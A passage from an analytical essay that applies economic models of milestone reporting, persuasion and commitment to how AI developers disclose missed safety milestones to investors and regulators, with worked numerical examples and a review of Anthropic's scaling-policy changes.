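Whether this makes the earlier check wasteful depends on how much the startup benefits from being funded. If a dollar of funding is worth less than a dollar to the startup, it still wants funding for as long as possible and chooses the same date, but stopping early destroys less value. At $47 million a year, the earlier check makes the two sides better off in total if the startup gets less than about 5 cents of benefit from each dollar. At $40 million a year, the milestone report makes them better off in total if that benefit is less than about 22 cents. The benefit might be that low for a company that spends nearly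 all its money on chips and electricity.

### A rule that covers only the milestone

If a law required a report on the milestone but let the startup decide when to announce completion, the investor would gain nothing in the model. Suppose that, at $40 million a year, the law fixes the milestone report at 1.90 years, the investor's preferred date. The startup can then wait until 1.51 years to begin reporting completion, instead of 1.43. This extra month or so of silence costs the investor the whole $1.3 million that the milestone report was worth, so the investor is back to breaking even. The startup is also worse off, because some projects now end early. The same happens at $47 million a year, where the startup would stay silent about completion for the first 0.59 years.

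This result depends on the startup's ability to keep adjusting whatever the law does not cover. The result may not matter to a regulator who wants failing projects to end sooner, since they still do. But a regulator who wants the investor to be better off has to require reporting of good news as well, or limit the startup's control of the terms in some other way.

A single reporting date also would not suit every project. A milestone report at 1.90 years is best for the investor in the $40 million project. In the $47 million project, the same date would give the investor an expected profit of less than $0.1 million, even if the investor learned of completion promptly, compared with $1.2 million for a report at 0.82 years. The best date depends on costs, the value of the result and the speed of work, and the startup probably knows more about all three than the regulator does.

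### When the agent can slack or lie

In Senkov's model, the startup always works at the same pace and cannot fake a milestone. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a similar two-stage project without either assumption. The agent can secretly divert the funding for its own benefit, and the project makes no progress while it does. Only the agent knows whether the first stage is complete, and nobody can verify its reports. The principal can see when the whole project is complete. The principal also writes the contract and can commit to it.

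In this model, the agent has no rival and both sides know that the project is sound, so a principal who could trust the agent to work would fund the project until it was finished. The deadline serves only to keep the agent working, because without one the agent could keep diverting funds indefinitely. The principal therefore offers a reward for finishing that shrinks over time, and ends the funding if the project takes too long.

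A single final deadline works well for a project with one stage but badly for a project with two. An agent who has not finished the first stage will give up as the deadline approaches. If each stage takes a year on average, the chance of finishing both in the last 0.2 years is about 1.8%, and in the last 0.1 years about 0.5%. Halving the time left cuts the chance of a reward to roughly a quarter but only halves the money the agent can divert, so at some point diverting it becomes the better choice.

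If the principal asked about the first stage shortly before that point and dismissed any agent who had not finished it, the agent would claim to have finished and divert the money for the remaining time. False reports of this kind seem to be common. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across them. The principal could instead pay an agent who admits to not having finished as much to leave as the agent could have diverted by staying. This makes honesty as attractive as lying and saves the principal some running costs.

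The best contract improves on this by getting more work done with the same amount of temptation. Suppose the $40 million startup can turn diverted funds into a private benefit of $2 million a year, or 5 cents on the dollar, and has no rival. Another new calculation, which solves Green and Taylor's equations for these numbers, gives the following contract.

- For the first 1.8 years the investor guarantees funding and asks for no report. This date is the soft deadline.
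- If the project is unfinished at the soft deadline, the startup has to say whether the first stage is complete. If it says yes, it has another 2.6 years to finish, after which the funding ends for certain.
- If it says no, a period of probation begins. The investor may end the project at any moment, at random, at a constant rate that gives the startup 2.6 more years on average.
- If the startup reports a completed first stage during probation, it gets the same final 2.6 years.

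A startup without a prototype gains nothing by lying. If it falsely claims to have one, it can divert funds for 2.6 years before the funding ends. If it tells the truth, it can expect 2.6 years of funding on average and still has some chance of earning the reward. The contract sets the reward so that working is just as attractive as diverting the money. A startup with a prototype strictly prefers to say so, because it has only one stage left, and a guaranteed 2.6 years is worth more to it than funding that lasts 2.6 years on average but could end at any time.

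Random termination is useful because a startup is very unlikely to complete two stages in a short time. A startup with no prototype would waste a short guaranteed extension, but a random choice between stopping now and getting the full 2.6 years for the second stage gives it a real chance of success. In the example, about 92% of projects eventually finish, and the startup expects to gain $8.9 million and the investor $8.4 million.

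The investor must be willing to carry out its threat to end the project, even though the project is still worth $6.1 million to the investor in expectation while the startup is on probation. An investor who was free to reconsider would let the project continue, and the startup, knowing this, would have less reason to work. Senkov's principal doesn't have this problem, because it wants to stop once it learns that the milestone is missing at the interim deadline. Green and Taylor assume that the principal can commit fully, and leave weaker commitment to later work. They also know of no funding body that openly uses random deadlines, though they note that the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation are vague about what happens when a progress report is late.

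### What remains of Senkov's results

Stopping every project that has no prototype by a fixed date works only if the investor can trust the reports. In a companion working paper, Green and Taylor let the investor see the first stage, and the best contract again had a fixed deadline for that stage. When only the agent can see whether the stage is complete, the certainty of dismissal at a fixed date leads agents to claim falsely that they have completed it. A law that required developers to report missed milestones, and reliably stopped those who had missed one, would face the same problem unless somebody could check the reports.

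The result that agents reveal bad news only in marginal projects does not carry over either, because in Green and Taylor's model the principal asks for a report at the soft deadline in attractive projects too. Even if the agent had all the bargaining power, the efficient contract would include the same request and the same probation, only later, so the principal's control of the contract is not the only reason for them. The report gives the agent a reason to keep working, which benefits both sides. In Senkov's model the work gets done regardless, so a report of bad news only takes funding away from the agent.

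Bargaining power still affects the date in both models. The principal prefers an early date and the agent a late one, and the later date allows more projects to finish. In the example with 5 cents on the dollar, the soft deadline is 1.8 years if the investor has all the bargaining power and about 7.4 years if the startup has it. Shifting bargaining power does not change which projects can start, and neither does a reporting law in Senkov's model.

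But the investor will fund fewer projects if the startup can divert funds. With no rival, Senkov's investor would fund any project that costs less than $50 million a year. Green and Taylor's investor will fund the $40 million project only if the startup can keep no more than about 11 cents of each dollar it diverts, and the $47 million project only if it can keep no more than about 2 cents. The investor has to pay the startup both to work and to be honest, and a marginal project does not earn enough to cover this.

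Reports that nobody can check are still worth having. Green and Taylor compare their contract with one for a project in which even the agent cannot tell whether the first stage is complete. The principal then has no need to pay for honesty, and an agent that doesn't know its progress is easier to keep at work. But the principal is still worse off, because it can no longer treat projects differently according to their progress. The principal also gains if reporting a completed stage takes the agent a little time and effort, such as filling in a formal document. Any agent considering a false report has to take this effort into account, but an agent that finishes the project before the soft deadline never has to make it. If reporting takes a lot of effort, it does more harm than good, because the principal has to compensate honest agents for it.

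### Who pays for the research

In both of these models the principal pays, so the agent wants to continue for too long. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) instead study a company that pays for research itself to persuade an evaluator to approve its product. Their main example is a drug company and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The product is either good or bad from the start, and trials gradually reveal which. The company wants approval either way, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

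Everyone sees the results as they arrive. The company gives up if the evidence becomes too discouraging, and the evaluator approves if it becomes favorable enough. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements that differ in who controls the level of evidence needed for approval, and they match these to stages in the history of American drug regulation.

In the early twentieth century, companies could decide when to bring a drug to market, and doctors and patients could only accept or refuse it. In the model, the company makes a single request for approval. It stops its trials as soon as the evaluator would approve the product. If the evaluator gains as much from a good product as it loses from a bad one, the company applies when the chance that the product is good reaches 50%. This is the prosecutor's strategy from *Bayesian Persuasion*, and the evaluator again gains nothing from the information.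 When trials cost almost nothing and neither side minds waiting, the company does as well as the prosecutor did, without committing to an investigation in advance.

A 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence when the first results did not satisfy it. An evaluator with this power demands a higher standard because it does not pay for the trials. The company then needs stronger evidence before it earns anything, so it abandons products that it would otherwise have kept testing. Amendments in 1962 let the FDA set its standard before the trials began. Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator should promise a lower standard than it would otherwise demand. The promise persuades the company to continue through discouraging results, and both sides are better off than when the evaluator decides as it goes along.

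Giving the evaluator control is not always best. If trials were free and nobody minded delay, an evaluator that set the standard would judge every product correctly. When trials are costly, companies give up too early under all three arrangements, and the problem is worst when the evaluator has the most power to hold out for more evidence. If trials cost more than a certain amount, the company and the evaluator do better in total when the company controls the process, even if this means approving more bad products. Their combined payoff includes the evaluator's loss from a bad product, but again not harm to outsiders.

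Giving the principal more control can therefore lead to too little research as well as too much. In Senkov's model, the principal pays for the research, and an early check stops work that the agent would have liked to continue. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a drug company pays, and a demanding evaluator discourages research that the evaluator would have liked the company to continue. An AI developer that pays for its own safety tests is in a similar position to the drug company, even if investors pay for the rest of the project.

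The results change again if the evaluator takes the company's costs and profits into account, as a government agency might. When the product's price is high, the company may run trials that are worth more to it than to society, and the agency should then commit to a stricter standard to discourage them. If the product looks poor from the start, the agency should block the trials. The FDA can do this because companies need its permission before they test a new drug on people. In 2013, according to figures cited by Henry and Ottaviani, it put 8.9% of 1,410 applications on hold and later authorised about half of those.

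Henry and Ottaviani's model assumes that results are public, which is a strong assumption for a company that runs its own trials. But they show that the outcome is the same if the company sees the results privately and can choose which to disclose, as long as it cannot fake them and the evaluator knows how long the research has lasted. An evaluator that knows a company has been testing for two years can ask for two years of results, but without knowing the duration it could not tell whether the company was hiding bad results or had only just begun.

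## Where the model fits AI safety and where it does not

Like the startup in Senkov's model, an AI developer builds in stages with investors' money and knows before they do whether a stage is complete. But a safety milestone differs from a prototype because investors can profit from a system that never reached it, and people who invested nothing may suffer the consequences.

### Who pays and who bears the harm

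In the model, the principal pays the full cost of continuing and receives the full prize. Investors in an AI developer pay for the chips, electricity and salaries. But if an AI system escaped its developer's control or helped criminals attack a hospital, most of the loss would fall on people who had no part in the funding agreement.

The developers also ignore part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the future profits of all of them. With three companies, each takes account of only a third of the danger its extra speed creates. Gan compares this race with a common rule that maximises the companies' joint profits, but even that rule leaves out losses to everyone else.

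The startup that costs $40 million a year can show what this does to reporting. The figures are again new calculations from Senkov's formulas. Suppose that the startup is an AI developer, that its first stage is a safety milestone, and that each year of development exposes outsiders to an expected harm of $7 million. The investors still face κ = 0.40. For society, meaning the investors and the outsiders together, a year of development costs $47 million, so κ is 0.47. (An expected harm of about $15 million from the finished system would give the same ratio.)

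When the developer sets the reporting terms, it never promises to report on the milestone, and its investors break even. Funding lasts two years on average, so the expected harm to outsiders, and therefore the loss to society, is $14.0 million. Prompt reporting of completion would reduce that loss to $2.2 million, because unnecessary spending and exposure would end sooner. Society gains only if the milestone is also checked. The check works best at 0.82 years, when society's expected gain is $1.2 million.

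Neither the investors nor the developer wants that check. Investors who hear promptly about completion expect a profit of $10.0 million, and a check at 0.82 years would reduce it to $8.8 million by ending projects that they would rather fund until at least 1.90 years. They would accept the early check only in exchange for hearing about completion sooner. The developer likes it even less because it cuts the chance of finishing from 80% to 52%. A milestone report is worth $3.4 million to society here, although it looked nearly worthless when only the benefit to investors was counted.

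The kind of rule that would help depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is below $5.7 million a year, prompt news of completion is enough for society to break even. Above $8.7 million, society would prefer that the project never started, and no reporting rule can change that. Nobody can estimate the harm from frontier AI that precisely. Gan runs the model with catastrophe probabilities of 75% and 25% as scenarios, not estimates. The harm is also unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. Gan's scenario puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month period. If that is right, the check can come later, as long as it comes before those three months.

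### Regulators that can only read reports

In Senkov's model, an investor gets information because it can refuse to pay. A regulator that can refuse permission for a training run or a release is in a similar position, except that it may also count the harm to outsiders. In the example, it would insist on the check that the investors did not need. A regulator that can only read reports has nothing to withhold, so in the model the developer has no reason to promise it anything.

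The federal review that the United States set up in June 2026 is more a way to inspect AI systems than to stop their development. The president's order lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, but developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). By the time of the review, a developer has already spent most of the money and has probably used the model internally.

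Reports to a weak regulator can still have an effect if they reach someone with more power, such as a legislature, a court or a large customer. Confidentiality makes this harder, because investors and customers cannot respond to a missed milestone that only the government knows about. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework behind the federal review and objected to a confidential process.

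### What a failed safety test reveals

In Senkov's model, a missed milestone shows only that time has passed. That assumption fits a safeguard that needs ordinary effort, such as Anthropic's goal of keeping central records of its development activities. It does not fit an evaluation, because when a monitoring system overlooks misbehaviour planted by testers, the developer learns something about whether its approach can work at all.

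Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, analyses a two-stage project that may be sound or unsound. Both kinds can complete the first stage, but a sound project does so at a faster rate, and only a sound one can complete the second. Write g for the first-stage rate of a sound project and b for that of an unsound one. If the agent works at full effort, the odds that the project is sound change as follows:

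odds after t years without a pass = starting odds × exp(−(g − b)t)

odds after a pass = odds just before it × g/b.

Suppose the project has an 80% chance of being sound, g is 1 and b is 0.25. A year without a pass lowers that chance to 65%, and two years lower it to 47%. A pass after one year raises it to 88%, but a pass after two years raises it only to 78%. Any pass later than about 1.85 years leaves the principal more doubtful than before the work began. News that a developer has met a milestone is therefore incomplete without the date. For an evaluation, the number of attempts matters in the same way, because a developer can adjust a model until it passes.

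Wolf's principal uses this information to allow more time for the second stage after an early pass and, if it can change the agent between stages, to replace one who passes late. It also gives up on a project that takes too long, even without the final deadline T that Senkov's principal needs as a reason to do so.

In Wolf's model, everyone sees when the first stage is complete. In Ali's *Disclosure in Multistage Projects* (2019), only the agent sees this, which is closer to a developer that runs its own tests. A bad project never completes a stage, and everyone sees when the whole project is complete. If the agent promises to report the first stage's completion immediately, silence is evidence that the project is bad. In one of Ali's examples, the project has an 80% chance of being good, and a good project has a 30% chance of completing its current stage in each period. After five periods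 without a report, the principal believes there is a 40% chance that the project is good, and after ten periods, 10%. Without the promise, the principal would know only that the project was unfinished, and would put the chance at 68% after five periods and 37% after ten.

The agent can therefore keep the principal longer by delaying its reports. Ali compares two ways to do this. The agent can promise to reveal everything on a later date, or it can stay silent until the principal is about to quit and from then on admit at random that there has been no success, just often enough that the principal stays whenever it hears no admission. Neither is always better. In an example where completion is worth ten times the cost of a period, the principal stays for eight periods without any reports. If a good project succeeds 40% of the time, a promise of full disclosure adds only one period, and the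 agent prefers random admissions. At 35%, the promise adds three periods, and the agent prefers it.

In Ali's model, an agent may volunteer bad news even about a project attractive enough that the principal would have started it without any promise. This contradicts Senkov's result because the two agents have different private information. Senkov's agent can offer news of completion first and loses relatively little by doing so, but Ali's agent doesn't have this option because everyone sees completion. An AI developer is somewhere in between, because the public sees a release but may not know about a finished model that the company uses internally. The developer therefore has some good news to offer, though probably less than a secretive quantum startup.

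An informative failure also changes the cost of promising bad news. In the earlier illustration, stopping cost the agent $10 million and gained the principal $4 million, after subtracting the $6 million value of the lost chance of success. If a failed test reduces the value of that chance to $2 million, the principal gains $8 million from stopping, and the agent still loses $10 million. If continuing would also cause the principal $5 million of harm, the principal gains $13 million from stopping. This is more than the agent loses, so the agent would promise this bad news before any good news. That reverses Senkov's order, but only because the principal bears the harm. Harm to outsiders does not affect the bargain unless something, such as liability, makes the company or its investors pay for it.

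### Shipping without the safeguard

An AI developer can often release a system after missing its safety milestone, whereas nobody can finish the quantum computer without first building the prototype. This difference is probably where the model fits AI safety worst, because it removes the investor's reason to stop.

Suppose the $40 million developer has one year of technical work left on average, with or without its safeguard. Under Senkov's condition for a project with one stage left, the investor keeps paying as long as the finished system is worth more than $40 million. With the safeguard, it is worth $100 million, so the investor would stop only if missing the milestone destroyed more than 60% of that value. If it destroyed less, the investor would continue whether the developer reported meeting or missing the milestone, so the developer could not win funding by promising to report.

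The milestone matters to the investor only if something outside the technology ties it to the investor's returns. A safety framework can do this, if the company follows it, by barring release until safeguards are ready, as OpenAI's does for models at its "High" level. Customers can also refuse to buy, and courts can award damages. Competition works against all of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, describes competition among developers as increasing the risk that they release unsafe systems. According to a comment in the same study, however, developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island accident because of the backlash. The prospect of backlash is a reason to prevent a visible disaster, but a missed milestone may never lead to one.

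Meeting a safety milestone does not guarantee that a developer will proceed carefully either. In Gan's model, racing companies put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety. If a rule raised the safety share to 25%, the companies would respond by raising the capability share to 75%, taking computing power away from their customers. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but the faster race would offset part of the benefit.

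### A rival's release as the final date

For an AI developer, the natural counterpart of T is a rival's next major release. As the earlier examples showed, bringing that release closer at first makes the developer more open with its investors. The $40 million developer has to promise a check on the milestone if the release is between 1.90 and 1.10 years away. If it is closer than that, investors refuse to start funding the project.

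An AI system that comes second is rarely worthless. In Gan's model, companies compete for the prize of leading the market, and arriving early improves a company's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. A company has a 55% chance of winning if it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and a 17% chance if it is a year behind them. If it loses, it keeps the rest of its business. An investor therefore has less reason to abandon a late project than the principal in Senkov's model does, and news of the delay is worth less.

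The rival's date also depends on what developers disclose. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies a two-stage race in which firms may gain by delaying or concealing an intermediate result. It describes an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's first success helps its opponent by showing that the stage is easier than it might have been. A reported failure could have the opposite effect and lead rivals to avoid a safety method that does not work. Rivals could also infer that the leader is in trouble and that this is the time to catch up.

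Sharing such information may benefit the companies as a group. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more capable system gets too far ahead of safety, the firms share a risk of disaster. They hold back when the risk is high enough, and may either hold back or race when it is intermediate. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its internal capabilities until deployment, because neither can quickly see whether the other is holding back.

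A developer has much less to gain from openness if it alone slows down as a result. Gan calculates that, for a company in the race to accept a month's delay, the delay must reduce the danger 33 times as much as it would have to under a common rule, mostly because delay lowers the company's chance of leading the market. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, so the figure is illustrative rather than an estimate. In the same model, restraint by one company also achieves much less than a rule for all.

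The pressure may be greatest on companies that are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. This is weak evidence about real companies, because the race was short and stylised and the analysis was exploratory rather than preregistered. Still, it suggests that the developers with the most reason to hide a missed milestone are also the most likely to release a model despite missing it.

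### Several audiences for one report

The agent in the model reports to a single principal, whereas an AI developer's report may reach investors, regulators, staff, customers and rivals, who can each respond differently. If customers read about a missed milestone and cancel contracts worth $5 million, the agent's cost in the earlier illustration rises from $10 million to $15 million, while the investor's benefit stays the same. A developer willing to tell its investors about a missed milestone privately may therefore refuse to publish it.

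Developers already give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise to publish a model's evaluations and risk classification, except where doing so would reveal commercially sensitive information or spread dangerous knowledge. It also found a commitment to share substantial detail, seemingly with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both exceptions can be legitimate, but they leave room for selective disclosure, in which a developer chooses which results to report to each audience according to how that audience will react.

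Some recent commitments mainly inform people inside the company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary White House agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". A board that learns of a missed milestone can stop the project, so it is a better audience than a regulator that cannot. But directors are accountable for the company's success and, as Gan points out, the agreement sets no penalties.

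Staff are an audience the developer cannot easily avoid, because they do the work. They can also talk to the press, as unnamed employees did in 2026. A missed milestone that hundreds of people know about is harder to hide than a small startup's missing prototype, although journalists will rarely get the full test results.

### Milestones that the developer writes

In Senkov's model, everyone knows what the first stage is, and the agent chooses only when to report on it. AI developers also choose what counts as a milestone. A developer that fears an informative failure can set a test that unsafe systems pass almost as easily as safe ones. This makes a pass less impressive, but it also limits the damage from a failure. In the example based on Wolf's formulas, sound projects passed at four times the rate of unsound ones, and an immediate pass raised the probability of a sound project from 80%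 to 94%. If sound projects passed at only 1.25 times the rate, an immediate pass would raise it to 83%. A year without a pass would lower it only to 77%, compared with 65% under the original test.

In Wolf's model, the principal chooses how informative the milestone is. Wolf finds in numerical examples that the principal is more likely to want a milestone when the project's initial chance of success is low. A regulator with serious doubts about a safety method might likewise want a demanding test early. The developer would prefer to avoid such a test if it could get funding and permission without one.

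Developers can also rewrite a milestone after work has begun, as Anthropic did when it moved the date of its security study. This can lead an investor to keep funding a project that it would have stopped if it had known about a miss. The $47 million developer promised its investor a check at 1.95 years. If the project is unfinished by then, there is a 34% chance that the first stage is incomplete, in which case the investor would lose $15.6 million on average by continuing, so it stops. Now suppose that the developer can move the date. It always does so when it has missed the milestone, and 30% of the time when it has met the milestone, for unrelated reasons. An investor who hears that the date has moved puts the chance of a miss at 63%, and keeps funding the project because continuing is still worth $2.9 million on average.

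An investor who expected the developer to rewrite its milestones would refuse to fund a project that loses money without an effective check. Investors in a more attractive project would not object, because they don't need the check. Developers are therefore most likely to keep the right to rewrite their milestones when money is easy to raise.

### Predictions that evidence could count against

A developer that reports no missed milestones may not have missed any, so testing the model requires a record of what was due and when. Public goals with dates, and archives of their earlier versions, provide part of that record. Several of the model's predictions still apply despite the differences between a startup's prototype and an AI developer's safety milestone, and each could turn out to be wrong.

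- Developers promise to report missed milestones mainly when their funding or permission is in doubt. A developer with eager investors and no regulator to satisfy would be a counterexample if it made promises as strong as those of a developer that was struggling to raise money.
- A body that can halt a project hears about missed milestones earlier and in more detail than one that can only read reports. The prediction fails if developers routinely tell both the same things at the same time.
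- Developers tell investors about a missed safety milestone when it threatens revenue or a release, and seldom otherwise. Regular notices about misses that delayed nothing would contradict this.
- When a developer sets the date of its own check, it picks a later date than an outsider with bargaining power would. Comparable projects under contracts or licences could show whether outsiders really do set earlier dates.
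- Developers avoid promising immediate results from safety tests that they may well fail. It would count against this if they often committed in advance to publish their most doubtful results within days.
- Close competition shifts bad news from public reports to private ones. If so, a developer whose rival is only weeks behind should publish fewer of its misses than one with a long lead.
- Developers postpone or rewrite a milestone before it is due more often than they admit afterwards that they missed it. A count of changes to published goals, set against later admissions, could show the reverse.

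## Whether a developer can bind itself to report bad news

The agent in Senkov's model reveals a missed milestone only because it promised to before the work began and cannot break that promise. Real developers can usually break theirs by keeping quiet, moving the date or rewriting the goal, and what they lose by doing so depends on the kind of promise they made.

### When the date arrives

The startup that costs $47 million a year promised its investor a check for a prototype at 1.95 years. Suppose that the date arrives and there is no prototype. If the startup admits this, the funding ends. If it can persuade the investor that the prototype exists, it can expect another $43.8 million before it finishes the machine or the rival's product arrives. (This figure and the others for the startup below are new calculations from Senkov's formulas.)

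The promise made sense at the start because without it the investor would have refused to fund the project, and the startup would have lost the $76.1 million of funding it could expect on average. By 1.95 years, however, the startup has received about $92 million, and keeping the promise can only cost it money. An investor who foresees this will not believe the promise, so the startup would benefit from a way to bind itself to it. *Slow persuasion* (2019) notes that in several related models, where one side can quit at any time, the informed side also gains from being able to commit.

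In Senkov's model, the penalties for faking evidence and the fixed terms of the contract both bind the agent. A developer may face only the penalties. Laws against fraud can deter it from claiming that a safeguard exists when it doesn't, but they do not stop the developer from moving the deadline.

In the basic model, the agent must also bind itself to report completion, because that news ends its funding too. Without any binding promise, it would get funding only for projects that cost up to $29.8 million a year. In practice, a developer that earns money from a release has its own reason to announce a finished product. If investors can rely on that, only marginal projects still depend on a binding promise. Developers have no similar reason to announce a missed milestone.

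### Bad news in small doses

In *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (2020), Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov study an agent that wants a principal to wait before taking an irreversible step. The agent cannot falsify a result but decides afresh at every moment what to disclose.

If the agent can fully commit, its best plan is to promise to reveal everything on a later date, and the principal waits because the information will be worth having. Without that commitment, the agent will be tempted to postpone again when the date comes, so the principal believes the promise only if the agent's bias is small, meaning that the two sides want to act at nearly the same time.

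An agent with a larger bias releases information a little at a time. Suppose an investor will quit if it thinks the chance of failure is above 50%, and its estimate has just reached that level. The agent runs a test with about a 4% chance of proving that the project will fail. If the test proves this, the investor quits. Otherwise its estimate falls to 48%, and it stays at least until the estimate climbs back to 50%. The investor may eventually hear the bad news, but only by chance and at a time it can't plan for. A developer in this position would make occasional, partial disclosures when investors or officials were losing patience, rather than give a full account on a date fixed in advance.

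### Promises that may not hold

A promise can also bind only some of the time, a case that Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin study in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's investigation gave a "guilty" result for three innocent defendants in seven, the most the judge would tolerate. Now suppose the prosecutor can secretly replace the result with "guilty" in one case out of five. To keep the overall rate at three in seven, the prosecutor has to make the official investigation more accurate, so that it accuses only two innocent defendants in seven. The judge then still convicts 60% of defendants.

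If the prosecutor can interfere in more than three cases out of seven, the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero, even if the official investigation is perfect. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a small loss of credibility can cause this kind of collapse more generally. They also find that the reader of a report sometimes gains when the institution behind it becomes weaker, because the sender then has to offer a more informative study.

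The $47 million startup's funding can collapse in a similar way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that its contract holds at the check, and a 20% chance that it can falsely claim to have a prototype without being caught. The investor will then fund the project only if the check is moved from 1.95 years to 1.61. If the contract is 65% reliable, the check has to be at 0.82 years, the date the investor prefers. If the contract is any less reliable, the investor won't fund the project whatever the date of the check, and the startup's expected funding falls from $61.8 million to zero.

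A developer that struggles to raise money therefore has good reason to make its promises enforceable, while one with eager investors does not.

### Reputation as a substitute

A developer that will need to be trusted again may keep a promise to report bad news even if no contract forces it to. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2024) study a sender who faces a series of receivers, each of whom knows something about the sender's record.

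A reputation for complete honesty is fairly easy to police, since one discovered false report is enough to destroy it. Partial honesty is harder to police because a judge who learns that a convicted defendant was innocent cannot tell whether the prosecutor cheated or whether this was one of the errors the rule allowed. To deter cheating, judges would have to punish some prosecutors who had followed the rule. Less detailed records can help, because a summary of many past cases shows whether the prosecutor kept to the agreed rate without exposing each error to punishment. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) discusses this use of coarse feedback and studies a related check, in which outsiders know only how often the sender should give each message. A developer that usually misses ten goals in forty could not report no misses without arousing suspicion, but it could still report a trivial miss in place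 of a serious one.

Senkov's agent promises to be completely honest on a fixed date, so the simple kind of reputation would be enough to hold it to that promise if the truth came out. Suppose the $47 million startup hides its missing prototype and, if caught, loses one future project of the same kind. It risks $76.1 million to gain $43.8 million, so honesty pays only if the chance of getting caught is above 58%. If the startup expects many more such projects, a lower chance is enough. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race has less to lose in the future if it is caught.

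Investors and customers may also never learn the truth. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) finds that whether receivers keep trusting a sender's test depends on which actions reveal the facts. If the sender's preferred action reveals nothing, receivers never abandon the sender's preferred test. A developer wants permission to continue, and continuing without a safeguard will often cause no visible harm. Its investors and customers would then have no reason to lose trust in it.

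Punishing a dishonest developer can also harm the punisher. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a long relationship in which the sender is the receiver's only source of expertise, as when an official advises a politician. The receiver could threaten to ignore a sender who lies, but after a lie both would be better off if they agreed to start again. When they can renegotiate like this, the receiver always does worse than it could if the threat were binding. A regulator that relies on a developer for most of its technical knowledge would find it similarly hard to ignore that developer after a lie.

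### An experiment with rules and commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested in the lab whether people respond to commitment as the theory predicts. A sender tries to persuade a receiver to guess that a ball is red. The receiver is paid for guessing correctly, and both know that the chance of red is one in three. The sender first chooses a plan for what to report about each color, then sees the ball and can revise the plan. Both players know the probability that the original plan, rather than the revision, takes effect, which is 20%, 80% or 100%. Under one rule the sender can send any message. Under the other the sender may stay silent but cannot misreport the color. The game has six versions, one for each combination of rule and probability.

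In theory, commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. If senders can lie and the plan takes effect only 20% of the time, receivers should ignore the messages and always guess blue. If senders can lie but the plan always takes effect, the sender should report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and the receiver should guess red two thirds of the time.

If senders cannot lie, a weakly committed sender will always show a red ball, so silence means the ball is blue and the receiver learns the color every time. A fully committed sender can do better by planning to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. The receiver should then guess red two thirds of the time and learn no more than when the sender could lie.

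As predicted, more commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not. But some senders behaved as though their plan did not bind them, revealing too much when they could not lie and too little when they could. As a result, receivers learned more under the rule against lying even where the theory predicted no difference. Students guessing the color of a ball face a very different situation from a company with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that a ban on false evidence is useful even for senders who have bound themselves to a plan.

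### Anthropic's policy before version 3.0

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described Anthropic's safety framework as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company would have to pause if the safeguards for the next capability level were not ready. In Senkov's terms, this was more a promise to stop than to report.

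The promise always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, its escape clause at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves several times. The October 2024 version extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because, the company said, the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated that standard. The company argued that the dangers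 involved did not call for protection against such insiders. That may be right, but an outsider could not easily distinguish this change from one made to meet a deadline.

### What happens now when Anthropic misses a goal

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

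Anthropic's goals with dates are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, calls these goals "not hard commitments" and makes four promises about goals that the company misses or changes.

- Anthropic will provide updates on whether it achieves its goals. The policy gives no deadline for an individual update.
- Every Risk Report, a document that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, will address changes to the roadmap and any failure to meet a goal.
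- Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it.
- Past roadmaps will stay available to the public.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that the company records every change and archives a goal after completing or "meaningfully" modifying it.

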